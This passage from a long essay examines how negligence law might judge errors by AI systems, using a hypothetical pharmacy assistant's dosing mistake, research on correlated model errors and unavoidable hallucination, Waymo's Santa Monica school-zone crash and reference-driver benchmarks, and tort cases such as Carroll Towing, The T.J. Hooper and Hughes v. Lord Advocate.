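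The chain could run several models and take a majority vote instead of choosing one. With the 20 imaginary models, a vote among any three would eliminate every error, as long as no two of them fail on the same message. Chen found that combining real models rarely beats the best single one on questions with checkable answers, partly because they often fail on the same questions.

### Models that fail together

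The one-in-a-million figure assumed that the 20 alternatives fail independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

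The effect is large when many models judge the same case. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, (3/4)<sup>20</sup> of the applicants, or 0.3%, would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interviews.

Chen measured how often every model fails on the same task, which would leave a lawyer with no better model to point to. He gave 67 models 330 competition mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. All the models failed on 7.9% of programming tasks and on 12.7% of graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice options.

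We can't work out this share from how often pairs of models fail together, which is what researchers usually report. Suppose three models answer four questions. In one version, all three models fail the first question, and a different single model fails each of the others. In another, no model fails the first question, and a different pair fails each of the others. In both versions, every model fails two of the four questions and every pair fails together on exactly one. But all three fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first version and on none in the second. So an expert who tells a court that two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5 has not told it whether any model on the market could have answered the question.

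Pairs of models also vary greatly in how often they make the same error. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) ran each model five times on difficult science questions. It measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when at least one of them was wrong. In four example pairs, the share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%. The chain would learn very little from checking its model against a rival if the two shared errors as often as the 46.5% pair.

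How closely models' errors correlate also depends on the kind of task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which scored models on 62 tasks, found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's scores, while the weaker models' scores had an average correlation of 0.90. The two best models in that study were the most independent, the reverse of what Kim, Garg and colleagues found. Sixty-two tasks is a small sample next to their thousands of questions, but it is enough to show that the correlation for a new task needs to be measured.

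When models' errors are correlated, another model's success is somewhat stronger evidence that the error was avoidable than it would be if the models were independent, because it at least shows that the message isn't one that every model gets wrong. But we can't conclude that an error was unavoidable because every model made it. People had solved all of the mathematics problems that none of Chen's 67 models could solve. The models may have learned the same mistake from the same web pages, and a pharmacy could get the interval from the medicine's leaflet without asking a model.

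When many models give the same apparently wrong answer, they are sometimes right. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, in a test of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven questions in the test, at least 36 of the 37 chose the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of those seven cases, the test's official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. If 20 models all give the customer's interval, the engineers should check the leaflet again before they look for a cause.

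### Counting all the injuries

Judging a system by its overall record avoids many of these difficulties. In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) proposes that an AI system should count as negligent if it causes injury more often than the humans and AI systems that do the same thing do on average. For driving, the measure could be accidents per mile. He argues that a standard based on people alone would be too low, since AI can and should outperform them on many tasks, and that there are often too few AI systems to base a standard only on them.

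This removes the selection problem, because the claimant can't search for a winner. It also counts the errors that an alternative model would have made elsewhere. And it still works when one system dominates the market. It may look as if the standard would then compare that system mostly with itself, but some algebra shows otherwise. If the system does a share *w* of the work and has an injury rate *r*, and everyone else has a rate *R*, the combined rate is

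*wr* + (1 − *w*)*R*

The system's own rate *r* exceeds this exactly when *r* exceeds *R*. So the system passes if it injures people no more often than everyone else does, however large its share.

Diamantis also says the standard would encourage firms to release all the algorithms that make us safer overall, and only those. Whether it would depends on who or what a new system replaces. Suppose pharmacists answer 10 million questions a year with 1 injury per 100,000, and older chatbots answer another 10 million with 9 per 100,000.

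| Who answers the questions | Injuries a year | Combined rate per 100,000 | Is the new assistant negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists and older chatbots | 1,000 | 5 | (not yet released) |
| A new assistant with a rate of 3 replaces the pharmacists | 1,200 | 6 | No |
| A new assistant with a rate of 6 replaces the older chatbots | 700 | 3.5 | Yes |

The assistant that passes the standard causes 200 more injuries a year, while the one that fails it prevents 300. The standard gives the right incentive when a new system takes work from everyone equally. But an assistant in a pharmacy is quite likely to take work mainly from pharmacists.

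Because the standard is an average, some assistants will fail it unless all the rates are equal. Even if every assistant on the market became excellent, those slightly worse than average would still be negligent. Small differences would also be hard to prove. An assistant that causes 100 injuries in a year could easily have caused between about 80 and 120 with the same underlying rate, so a single year's figures can't distinguish its rate from a market average 10% lower.

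The customer may have a simpler complaint, that the chain left out a cheap safeguard. Suppose the chain's assistant causes 1 injury per 100,000 conversations and every other assistant causes 2. The chain passes a comparison of rates, and all 100 injured customers lose, even if the chain could have prevented most of the injuries by running each conversation three times. The comparison doesn't account for what a fix would have cost. A low rate is therefore good evidence that the chain was right to offer an assistant, but weak evidence that it was right to leave out the safeguard. The reasonable alternative design test suits this complaint better, because the claimant can name the safeguard and estimate its cost.

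### Proofs that some errors are unavoidable

Mathematical proofs that every language model makes things up rest on assumptions that a pharmacy assistant need not meet. A supplier might still cite them in response to all these comparisons.

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider facts that follow no pattern, such as what a particular person had for lunch. A statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good uses the share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training data as a good estimate of the share in new text that the model has never seen. If 20% appear once, about 20% of the facts in new text will be new to the model.

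Now suppose the model is calibrated, which means roughly that the probabilities it gives to different kinds of statement match how often such statements occur in real text. It must then put about 20% of its probability on statements it has never seen. It can't tell the true ones from the false ones, and far more of them are false. Nearly all of that 20% therefore goes to falsehoods, and the bound is approximately

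rate of made-up facts ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration

with some small corrections for the size of the sample. The bound holds even if every statement in the training data is true.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to other kinds of error by comparing writing an answer with judging one. Any model that writes answers can also serve as a judge, by accepting an answer if the model gives it a high enough probability. If the resulting judge often confuses right and wrong answers, the model must also write wrong ones. For questions with the same numbers of right and wrong answers, they prove that

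error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − (number of right answers / number of wrong answers) − miscalibration

The judge's error rate comes from a test in which half the answers are right and the other half are drawn at random from the wrong ones. If a question has one right answer and a million wrong ones, the middle term hardly matters. But if the customer's question has one right answer and three wrong ones, the middle term is one third, and the bound is informative only if the judge is wrong more than a sixth of the time.

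The first proof also applies poorly to the dosing interval of a common medicine, because that fact appears on thousands of web pages rather than one. Kalai and Vempala say their argument gives no statistical reason for a model to make up facts that usually appear more than once. The proof would apply better to a rare medicine or an unusual combination of two.

Both proofs also concern a model that has only learned to predict text. Such training rewards calibration, but developers then train the model further, which can change how it answers. The bounds do not apply to a model that may decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out that a program could look up a fixed list of questions and answers and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never make anything up, but it would predict text very poorly.

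They argue that so many models guess instead of saying "I don't know" because of how models are usually scored. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can only help the score. They suggest deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, so that guessing raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above *t*. With *t* at 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points.

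For the pharmacy, *t* should be much higher. An error costs $50,000, so if having a pharmacist answer costs $5, the assistant should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 1 in 10,000. Its chance of being wrong on the customer's message was 3%, so the expected cost of answering was $1,500. The assistant may not detect that its chance of error is so high, but the chain can get a rough warning by running the message three times and passing it to a pharmacist unless all three answers agree. If the runs are independent and only one wrong answer is possible, this sends about 290 of the 3,300 similar conversations a year to a pharmacist and reduces the expected errors across all 3,300 from about 100 a year to about one in 11 years. Like a majority vote, it doesn't catch the error when the model gets a message wrong every time.

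## Whether a careful human would have avoided it

In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the British psychologist James Reason recommended a "substitution test", which he credited to the aviation researcher Neil Johnston. Investigators imagine someone else with similar training and experience in the worker's position. If that person would probably have made the same error, given how things looked at the time, Reason saw little point in blaming the worker. He suggested asking the worker's colleagues whether they could be sure they would have done better.

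Whether a careful human would have avoided the failure depends on the resources that human has. Suppose the pharmacy chain shows the customer's message to 50 pharmacists. Two of them (4%) misread the abbreviation when they answer from memory, but none do when they can check the leaflet, as they would at the counter. The assistant's 3% failure rate looks normal compared with pharmacists working from memory, but poor compared with those who can check the leaflet.

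### The reference driver

Colleagues in a substitution test know how the accident ended, which makes it hard for them to judge what they would have done. For car crashes, engineers can replace the colleagues with a reference driver, a mathematical model of how a specified kind of human driver would respond in a reconstructed crash.

Waymo calls its main model of a human driver NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". This driver is never drunk or sleepy and never looks away from the danger. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues acknowledge in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) that no such person exists, because all drivers sometimes take their eyes off the road.

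The hard part is deciding how fast this driver reacts. A traditional approach gives everyone a fixed reaction time, such as 1.25 seconds for a car that brakes ahead. But people respond faster when a danger develops faster. Waymo (2022) gives the example of a car in front that suddenly brakes hard, which gets a quicker response than one that slows gradually. The model therefore uses the ramp-up time, which runs from the first surprising sign of danger to the point where the danger is unmistakable. For rear-end conflicts, Waymo's researchers fitted a straight line to 36 crashes and near-crashes from a study that had recorded ordinary people's driving:

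response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time (in seconds)

The driver responds in 0.63 seconds if the danger is obvious at once, and in 1.1 seconds if it takes a second to become obvious.

Waymo can make the benchmark stricter by lowering the first number, which is roughly like choosing a driver with quicker reactions. Kusano and colleagues report that the company compares its cars with a driver who reacts faster when the danger involves a pedestrian or cyclist than when it involves another vehicle. The modeled driver also has one advantage over a real one, because the model tries braking, swerving left and swerving right and keeps whichever turns out best, while a real driver has to pick one without knowing the result.

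The simulation changes only the response, so the other road user's surprising move and everything that led up to it stay the same. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) applied the method to reconstructions of fatal crashes. In the 16 conflicts that Waymo's simulated car entered, the reference driver removed 84% of the risk of serious injury and Waymo's system removed 93%. So an attentive human would have prevented most of the harm in these crashes, which makes this a demanding benchmark for reactions. But Scanlon and colleagues distinguish between avoiding a conflict and responding to one that has begun, and they measured only the response.

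### What happened in Santa Monica

The fullest public account of the Santa Monica crash is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the US agency that investigates transport accidents. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger at a stop sign in front of an elementary school. It then turned left onto 24th Street and drove north with nobody inside. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

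Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for the stop sign. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, walked round its front and hurried across the street through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph, but it was still a school zone, and a 15 mph stretch had ended only about 40 feet earlier.

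NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened the regulator's investigation, adds that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. It describes the SUV that hid the girl as double-parked, but the later NTSB account, which draws on video, describes it as waiting in the queue. In both accounts, she came out from behind a stationary vehicle near a school at drop-off time.

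Waymo says its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and hit her at under 6 mph, whereas its modelled human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee in February, "I believe that we mitigated harm" (The Washington Times, 2026).

The official investigators have not yet said whether they agree. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* still listed the case as ongoing in June 2026, with no finding on probable cause.

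It is also unclear whether the car had been speeding. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that it was probably over the 15 mph limit moments earlier, since it was doing 17 when the girl appeared. That may be right, but the car could also have sped up after leaving the 15 mph zone. Hard braking from 17 to 6 mph takes about 10 feet on a dry road, so the car was perhaps 30 feet past the zone when it began to brake. A car can go from 15 to 17 mph in that distance with quite gentle acceleration, and this one had turned from a stop sign shortly before. Waymo's speed log would show whether it exceeded the limit inside the zone.

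### What two miles per hour would have changed

Simple physics shows how much the outcome depended on the car's speed before the girl appeared. The figures below are illustrative, not a reconstruction of the crash.

With constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over each foot. Between the point where the Waymo car began to brake and the point of contact, the square of its speed fell by at least

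17<sup>2</sup> − 6<sup>2</sup> = 289 − 36 = 253

A car that started braking at the same point, equally hard, would therefore have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been going slower than √253, or about 15.9 mph, so a car going 15 mph would not have hit her. The real threshold may be slightly higher because Waymo says "under 6".

We can do the same for the modelled human. At 14 mph on contact, the square of the speed has fallen by only 17<sup>2</sup> − 14<sup>2</sup> = 93. If the human brakes as hard as the car did, the missing 160 is the result of braking later. The ground covered during that delay shrinks in proportion to speed, so for a human who starts at *v* mph,

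(contact speed)<sup>2</sup> = *v*<sup>2</sup> − 253 + 160 × *v*/17

and a negative result means that the car stops in time.

| Speed before braking | Contact speed with Waymo's reactions | Contact speed with the modelled human's reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | no contact | 11 mph |
| 13 mph | no contact | 6 mph |
| 11 mph | no contact | no contact |

Both sides can use this table. The modelled human driving at 15 mph would have hit the girl harder than the Waymo car did at 17, and would have had to drive below about 12 mph to avoid her. But the Waymo car could have avoided her by driving only slightly slower, because it reacts so quickly.

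The table assumes that the girl would have been in the same place. She was crossing from the car's left and it hit her near its right headlight, so she had nearly got past. A car that had been slower for the previous few seconds would have arrived later and might have missed her without braking. A much slower car would have arrived after the girl had crossed, or perhaps as another child stepped out.

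The figures in the human column are also sensitive to the assumed reaction time. If both drivers brake at 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity, which is hard but realistic on a dry road, a delay of about 0.27 seconds accounts for the difference between 6 and 14 mph. Changing the human's reaction time by a tenth of a second changes the contact speed by about 2 mph. Waymo's announcement gives the 14 mph figure but not the reaction time used to calculate it, so an outside expert cannot tell how strict a benchmark the company chose.

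### How far back should the replay start?

The roboticist Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks Waymo started its comparison too late. Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, argues that a careful and competent driver adjusts to the risks of a place before any particular danger appears. Children often come out from between cars at school drop-off, but the reference driver model leaves out the benefit of expecting this. He told Axios' *Robot vs. human* that a careful, competent driver would have avoided the panic stop by adapting to the chaos of drop-off, or would have taken another route. He also pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

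The objection also applies to the reaction time. The model measures it from the first *surprising* sign of danger, and what surprises a driver depends on what the driver expected. A driver who expects the road to stay clear is surprised when a child's head appears past the bumper, but one who expects children may already be braking when a car door opens in the queue. Whoever applies the model has to choose the driver's expectations, and that choice determines much of the result.

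Waymo's defenders can reply that real people don't drive like Koopman's driver. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco says in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many humans in a school zone, and that a faster car would have caused a much more severe collision. Peña (2026) reports in *Written Testimony* that Waymo's cars are involved in 12 times fewer injury-causing crashes with pedestrians than human drivers over the same distance in similar conditions.

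That record is strong evidence that replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars protects pedestrians overall. It is much weaker evidence about driving near schools, which is a small part of the total. Koopman cites data suggesting that Waymo's cars do perhaps ten times worse than humans around stopped school buses, and the NTSB is investigating a case in Austin in which one passed a bus loading students. In their own testing, Kusano and colleagues compare the car with the reference driver separately for each kind of conflict, so that a good average can't hide a bad result in one group.

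A better reply is that Koopman doesn't say how slowly a careful human would have driven. Driving slowly enough prevents any collision of this kind, so after an accident a critic can always claim that a careful person would have driven that slowly. The human in the table had to be driving below 12 mph, less than half the posted limit, to avoid the collision. If hardly anyone drives past that school at 12 mph, it is unfair to say that a competent human would have.

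But investigators could measure this by recording how fast people drive along 24th Street at drop-off time when cars are queuing and children are about, and looking at the drivers who are slower and more attentive than most. If those drivers typically drive at 11 mph, Koopman is right about this crash, but if they drive at 16 mph, the modelled human should start at that speed and Waymo's comparison holds up well. Neither side has published such figures.

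Waymo has since moved some way towards Koopman's position. In June 2026 it introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a successor to NIEON. Waymo (2026) calls ReD a benchmark for a "careful and competent human driver" and says it can model how such a driver anticipates risks and stays out of a conflict altogether.

ReD is based on *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Waymo and Delft University of Technology. The paper's simulated driver continually predicts what other vehicles might do. It accumulates "surprise" as its current plan looks worse, and makes a new plan when the surprise passes a threshold. It assumes that others will obey the rules of the road until they visibly break them.

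Schumann and colleagues tested the model on a car braking ahead, an oncoming car drifting across the centre line, and a car turning right at a junction without giving way. The model matched human behaviour fairly closely, including the failures. When the oncoming car drifted moderately, leaving no clear escape on either side, most of the people in a driving simulator crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of runs. Letting the model consider ten times as many possible plans reduced its crash rate to 52%.

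By Reason's test, a driver who crashes in that situation is excused because most people would have done the same. It is less clear that a machine deserves the same excuse when more computing would have prevented many of the crashes. Each of the three scenarios also involves only one other car, in plain view, so they don't show how ReD would approach a line of parked cars with children behind them. The most informative use of ReD would be to rerun the Santa Monica crash with it, starting at the school gate, but Waymo has not published such a rerun.

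Until somebody does this, the verdict depends on where the replay starts. If it starts when the girl becomes visible, Waymo's car did better than an attentive human. If it starts 40 feet earlier, a car that kept to 15 mph for another two seconds would not have touched her. If it starts at the drop-off, the car had no passenger to hurry for, so it could have crept along the queue or left by another street. Koopman goes back further, to Waymo's decision to serve schools at drop-off time. He thinks Waymo arguably should not have done so while investigators were looking into its cars' behaviour around school buses.

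Philosophers have the same trouble deciding what may vary when they ask what someone "could have" done, but here it seems reasonable to start the replay when the warning signs became available to the driver, because from then on a careful driver would have had grounds to act differently. In Santa Monica these signs were the school, the queue and the other children, and the car had stopped right in front of the school. We can say that a driver should have slowed down for them without knowing that this particular girl would run out. That judgment is fair if we would ask for the same caution on all the mornings when no child runs out.

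Smith (2026), in *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, gives another reason to start the comparison early. He argues that these cars do have drivers, which are the companies that develop and deploy them. If the company is the driver, a comparison that covers only the last second leaves out most of the driving, because the company chooses speeds and routes months in advance, with time to think.

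### The "careful and competent" driver in law

According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), everyone accepts "better than a human" as the standard for self-driving cars. Regulators outside the United States have mostly chosen to compare the cars with a better driver than the average human, who is sometimes drunk, tired or on the phone.

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. Its guidance describes a competent and careful human driver who, when another car cuts in, takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. The system must avoid the collisions that this driver would have avoided. ISO 34502, an international testing standard which Kusano and colleagues quote, suggests a similar requirement based on "a competent and careful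 human driver".

The UN figures have the same limitation as Waymo's first model, because timing starts only when the other car makes its move. This matters less on a motorway, where there are no pedestrians, than outside a school.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same words for a broader standard. The government must write a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The phrase resembles the British definition of careless driving, which is driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. People can commit that offence by going too fast for the conditions, even if they react instantly when something goes wrong. The British standard could therefore cover anticipation as well as reactions, if the principles include it.

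The Act became law in May 2024, but most of the system it creates still needs detailed regulations. In June 2025 ministers said they aimed to have it fully working in the second half of 2027. Britain's "careful and competent" standard still depends on those future rules, while manufacturers already have to meet the narrower UN version before they can sell a car.

The United States had no national equivalent when Waymo and Tesla asked Congress for federal standards in February 2026. NHTSA asked whether the car in Santa Monica had used "appropriate caution", which sounds much like the British idea, but the agency has no written definition of a careful driver to measure the car against.

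### When a human is the wrong comparison

As machines improve, a human benchmark becomes too easy to meet. The Waymo car reacted about a quarter of a second faster than an attentive person would have, and the company cites this as proof of good driving. But with that reaction time, the car could have avoided the girl entirely by driving at 15 mph instead of 17, which would have added about 1.6 seconds over 300 feet of road. Because the car already meets the human benchmark, the company has no reason under that benchmark to ask whether the delay would have been worth it.

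We could instead compare the system with itself under a more cautious policy, as the middle column of the table does. This finds easy improvements that a human comparison would miss. But if it were the only standard for blame, makers would be penalized for good engineering. A rival whose car reacted as slowly as a person could say that even driving at 15 mph would not have saved the girl, while the maker of the faster-reacting car would be at fault. It therefore seems wiser to keep the careful human as a minimum that every system must meet, and to use the system's own abilities to decide what more its makers should have done.

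Another replacement is the overall record, as in Diamantis's proposal to compare injury rates across everyone who does the same work. This requires good data, which are scarce for self-driving cars. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports on a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which could estimate Waymo's crash rate only because Waymo chooses to publish its driverless mileage. No other major robotaxi operator publishes this figure. The researchers also had to discard about a quarter of the reported crashes because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or were not really crashes.

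Some systems do things that no person does, so there is no careful human to compare them with. A pharmacist who answered 100 questions a day, 250 days a year, would need 400 years to get through the pharmacy assistant's 10 million yearly conversations. A pharmacist who tends to misread an abbreviation puts their own customers at risk, but a colleague at the next branch may read it correctly. The assistant has the same weakness at every branch. The 50 pharmacists can tell us whether the message was confusing, but not how carefully a chain should check for an error that it is about to repeat in thousands of conversations. The chain can also search a whole year's conversations for the abbreviation in an afternoon, which no pharmacist could ever do.

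In cases like these, investigators can use the company's own claims about what the system would do. Peña asks Congress to make manufacturers write a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. After an accident, an investigator can check whether the argument covered the situation and whether its assumptions were true. If the pharmacy's safety case assumed that customers write out the names of medicines in full, the accident shows that the assumption was false, and reading a few hundred real messages would have revealed this earlier.

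The obvious weakness is that companies would set the test for their own systems. An outside firm, TÜV SÜD, has audited Waymo's programme and found that it follows industry standards for safety cases, but a safety case can meet those standards and still be wrong about school drop-offs. Smith wants companies to explain why they believe their systems are reasonably safe, keep that explanation up to date and be candid about failures. Publishing the video from Santa Monica would be a start. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, has asked for it because it would show what the girl was doing before she stepped out from behind the car.

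## Foreseeability and reasonable care

When the pharmacy's engineers rerun the customer's message, the assistant gets it wrong 3% of the time. The previous version made no errors in 200 reruns. These results don't yet show that anyone was negligent, because negligence is a fault in people. Employees of the pharmacy chain and its supplier chose the model and decided how to test it and how much to spend on checking its answers. They made these decisions before the customer sent the message, and what the model did afterwards doesn't change whether they were careful.

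The main argument for judging people by the care they took is that they must act without knowing the outcome. Suppose two chains buy the same assistant and test it equally well, but only one has a customer who is harmed because of an unlucky random seed. It would be strange to call one chain careful and the other careless. Negligence law only partly follows this reasoning, because nobody can sue until somebody is hurt. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits no one. The driver may get a ticket but won't have to pay damages for negligence.

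### The elements of a claim

Lawyers commonly divide negligence into duty, breach, factual cause, scope of risk and damage. The claimant has to prove that each is more likely than not.

Defendants rarely contest duty, because most modern courts recognise a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others. Some exceptions matter for AI. People usually have no duty to stop a third party from doing harm, and only a limited duty to avoid causing purely financial or emotional harm. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that if a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a consumer, the consumer may have no claim in negligence. The pharmacy's customer suffered a physical injury, so duty should not be difficult to establish.

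Breach means failing to act as a reasonably careful person would have in the same position. The standard is the same for everyone who does the same thing. As Choi explains, a new teenage driver has to meet the same standard as a professional racing driver, and an AI developer can't plead ignorance of a commonly used technique. But developers don't have to adopt cutting-edge research that few people use in practice.

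To prove factual cause, the customer has to show that the injury would not have happened if the chain had taken the precaution it left out. Showing that the assistant's answer led to the injury is not enough. A precaution that stops 80% of errors like this one would probably have stopped this one, but if it stops only 40%, the customer will ordinarily lose, even if the chain was careless to leave it out. Courts sometimes relax this requirement when proof is very difficult. For example, when a maker fails to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the user would have heeded a warning.

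The injury must also come from the risk that made the conduct careless. It is careless to hand a loaded gun to a small child because the child may shoot somebody. If the child drops the gun on somebody's toe, the injury falls outside that risk. If a customer falls ill after following a wrong dosing interval from a medicines assistant, the illness is well within the risk of running the assistant without proper checks. The illness is also the damage that the claim requires.

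### What a second check is worth

The best-known test for breach comes from an accident in New York harbour in 1944. A barge broke loose, struck a tanker and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore, as he had been for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept somebody on board. He compared the burden of the precaution, *B*, with the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. On his formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent if

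*B* < *P* × *L*

He decided that the owner should have had a man on board during working hours.

When a precaution only reduces a risk, we have to compare its cost with the loss it would prevent. Suppose the pharmacy chain could have added a second program to read every message, compare the answer with the leaflet and hold back any answer that disagreed. This check costs $0.002 a conversation, or $20,000 a year for 10 million conversations. It catches 80% of wrong intervals and misses the rest because it sometimes misreads a message in the same way as the assistant.

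Now suppose that 100 customers a year send a message with the same ambiguous abbreviation. With a failure rate of 3% and a cost of $50,000 per error, the expected loss from these messages is

100 × 3% × $50,000 = $150,000 a year

The check prevents 80% of this loss, or $120,000, which is six times its cost. Leaving it out therefore looks careless if the chain could have foreseen the risk. The omission looks even more careless if the check works equally well on all 100 of the chain's harmful errors, since it would then prevent $4 million in losses.

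The formula also shows when the chain can stop adding precautions. With the check in place, the remaining errors cost about $1 million a year. Paying a pharmacist $5 to read each of the 10 million answers would cost $50 million, so the chain does not have to do it, even though some customers will still be hurt.

Critics of the formula find that last result troubling because the chain saves the money while the customers bear the risk. The legal scholar Gregory Keating, among others, argues that people who expose others to serious injury owe them more than a favourable balance of costs and benefits. A defender can reply that precautions also burden customers, by raising prices or removing a useful service. That reply is reasonable for the $50 million review, but it doesn't help the people who are injured anyway, and their position is part of the case for strict liability.

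The numbers are also often unknown. Hand admitted in a later case that nobody can really measure them. The 3% in the pharmacy calculation comes from reruns after the accident, but a court should use the estimate a careful chain would have made beforehand, which might have been much vaguer.

Jurors seldom hear the formula either. California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, requires them to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation and mentions no calculation. In experiments that W. Kip Viscusi published in 2000, mock jurors tended to punish a company for weighing the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save. Still, the formula is useful for organising the evidence when a precaution is as cheap as the pharmacy's check, because even large errors in the estimates would not change the answer.

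### When nobody else takes the precaution

The chain may reply that no other pharmacy runs a second check. Hand rejected this defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the American east coast in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed forecasts that would have sent them into harbour. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Hand held these tugs' owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged" in adopting a cheap and available device.

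Following common practice or a written technical standard is evidence of reasonable care, but not a full defence. In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) surveyed a fairly small set of reported American cases on technologies from railways to digital platforms. They found that complying with a standard almost never settles a case, and that breaking one is rarely enough on its own to lose it. They expect courts to be at least as cautious with AI standards, because organisations are writing these before engineers have much experience of accidents.

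Doctors get more protection. In 1954 John Bolam broke his hips during electroconvulsive therapy after hospital staff neither gave him a muscle relaxant nor held him down. Doctors disagreed about whether relaxants were worth the risk. In *Bolam v. Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree, and the hospital won. Since *Bolitho* (1997), English courts can reject such a practice if it has no logical basis. American courts also generally judge doctors by the customary practice of their profession.

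Choi thinks a customary standard may suit AI developers too, because their methods change quickly and experts disagree about which are best. Courts could still punish practices that everybody recognises as bad, and developers would have to explain their customs in public. But a few large companies may determine what is customary. Eric Goldman's blog says of the Walters case that OpenAI "essentially sets its own industry standard" and so will probably always meet it.

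Judging the pharmacy by customary practice would not necessarily help it. A pharmacist who was unsure of an abbreviation and answered without looking it up would struggle to find a responsible body of pharmacists to defend this. The chain should not escape the profession's standard by giving the pharmacist's work to software, or customers would lose protection when they stop dealing with a person.

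### How much detail must the chain foresee?

The chain's best defence is that nobody could have predicted this error. Out of millions of possible messages, this one happened to contain an abbreviation that the model misreads 3% of the time. The customer will reply that wrong answers about medicines were bound to hurt somebody. The two sides agree on the facts but disagree about how specifically the chain had to foresee the harm.

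| Description of the harm | Chance that it happens at least once in a year |
|---|---|
| The assistant makes some kind of mistake | Practically certain |
| It gives a wrong dosing interval and injures somebody | Practically certain (about 100 cases expected) |
| It misreads this abbreviation and injures somebody | About 95% (3 cases expected) |
| It injures this particular customer, in a single conversation | About 1 in 100,000 |

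Courts usually require a defendant to foresee the general kind of harm, but not exactly how it happens. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the vapour exploded and burned him badly. Nobody would have expected an explosion, but burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, so he won.

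A year later, an English court took a narrower view in *Doughty v. Turner Manufacturing*. A worker knocked a cover into a vat of molten liquid. The liquid did not splash anyone, but a minute or two later a chemical reaction that nobody then knew about threw it over a man nearby. He lost because the court held that burns from an eruption were unforeseeable, even though burns from a splash were foreseeable. If the judges had described the harm as "burns from the vat", he might well have won.

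These cases suggest that a court can reach either result by choosing how to describe what happened. "Could have done otherwise" raised the same problem, because the answer depended on what we allowed to vary. Here we can limit the choice by asking how much somebody would have needed to know to take the precaution. The second check compares every interval with a leaflet, so the chain needed to foresee only that the assistant would sometimes get intervals wrong. If the only possible precaution had been to add this abbreviation to a list of ambiguous terms, the chain would have needed to foresee trouble with the abbreviation.

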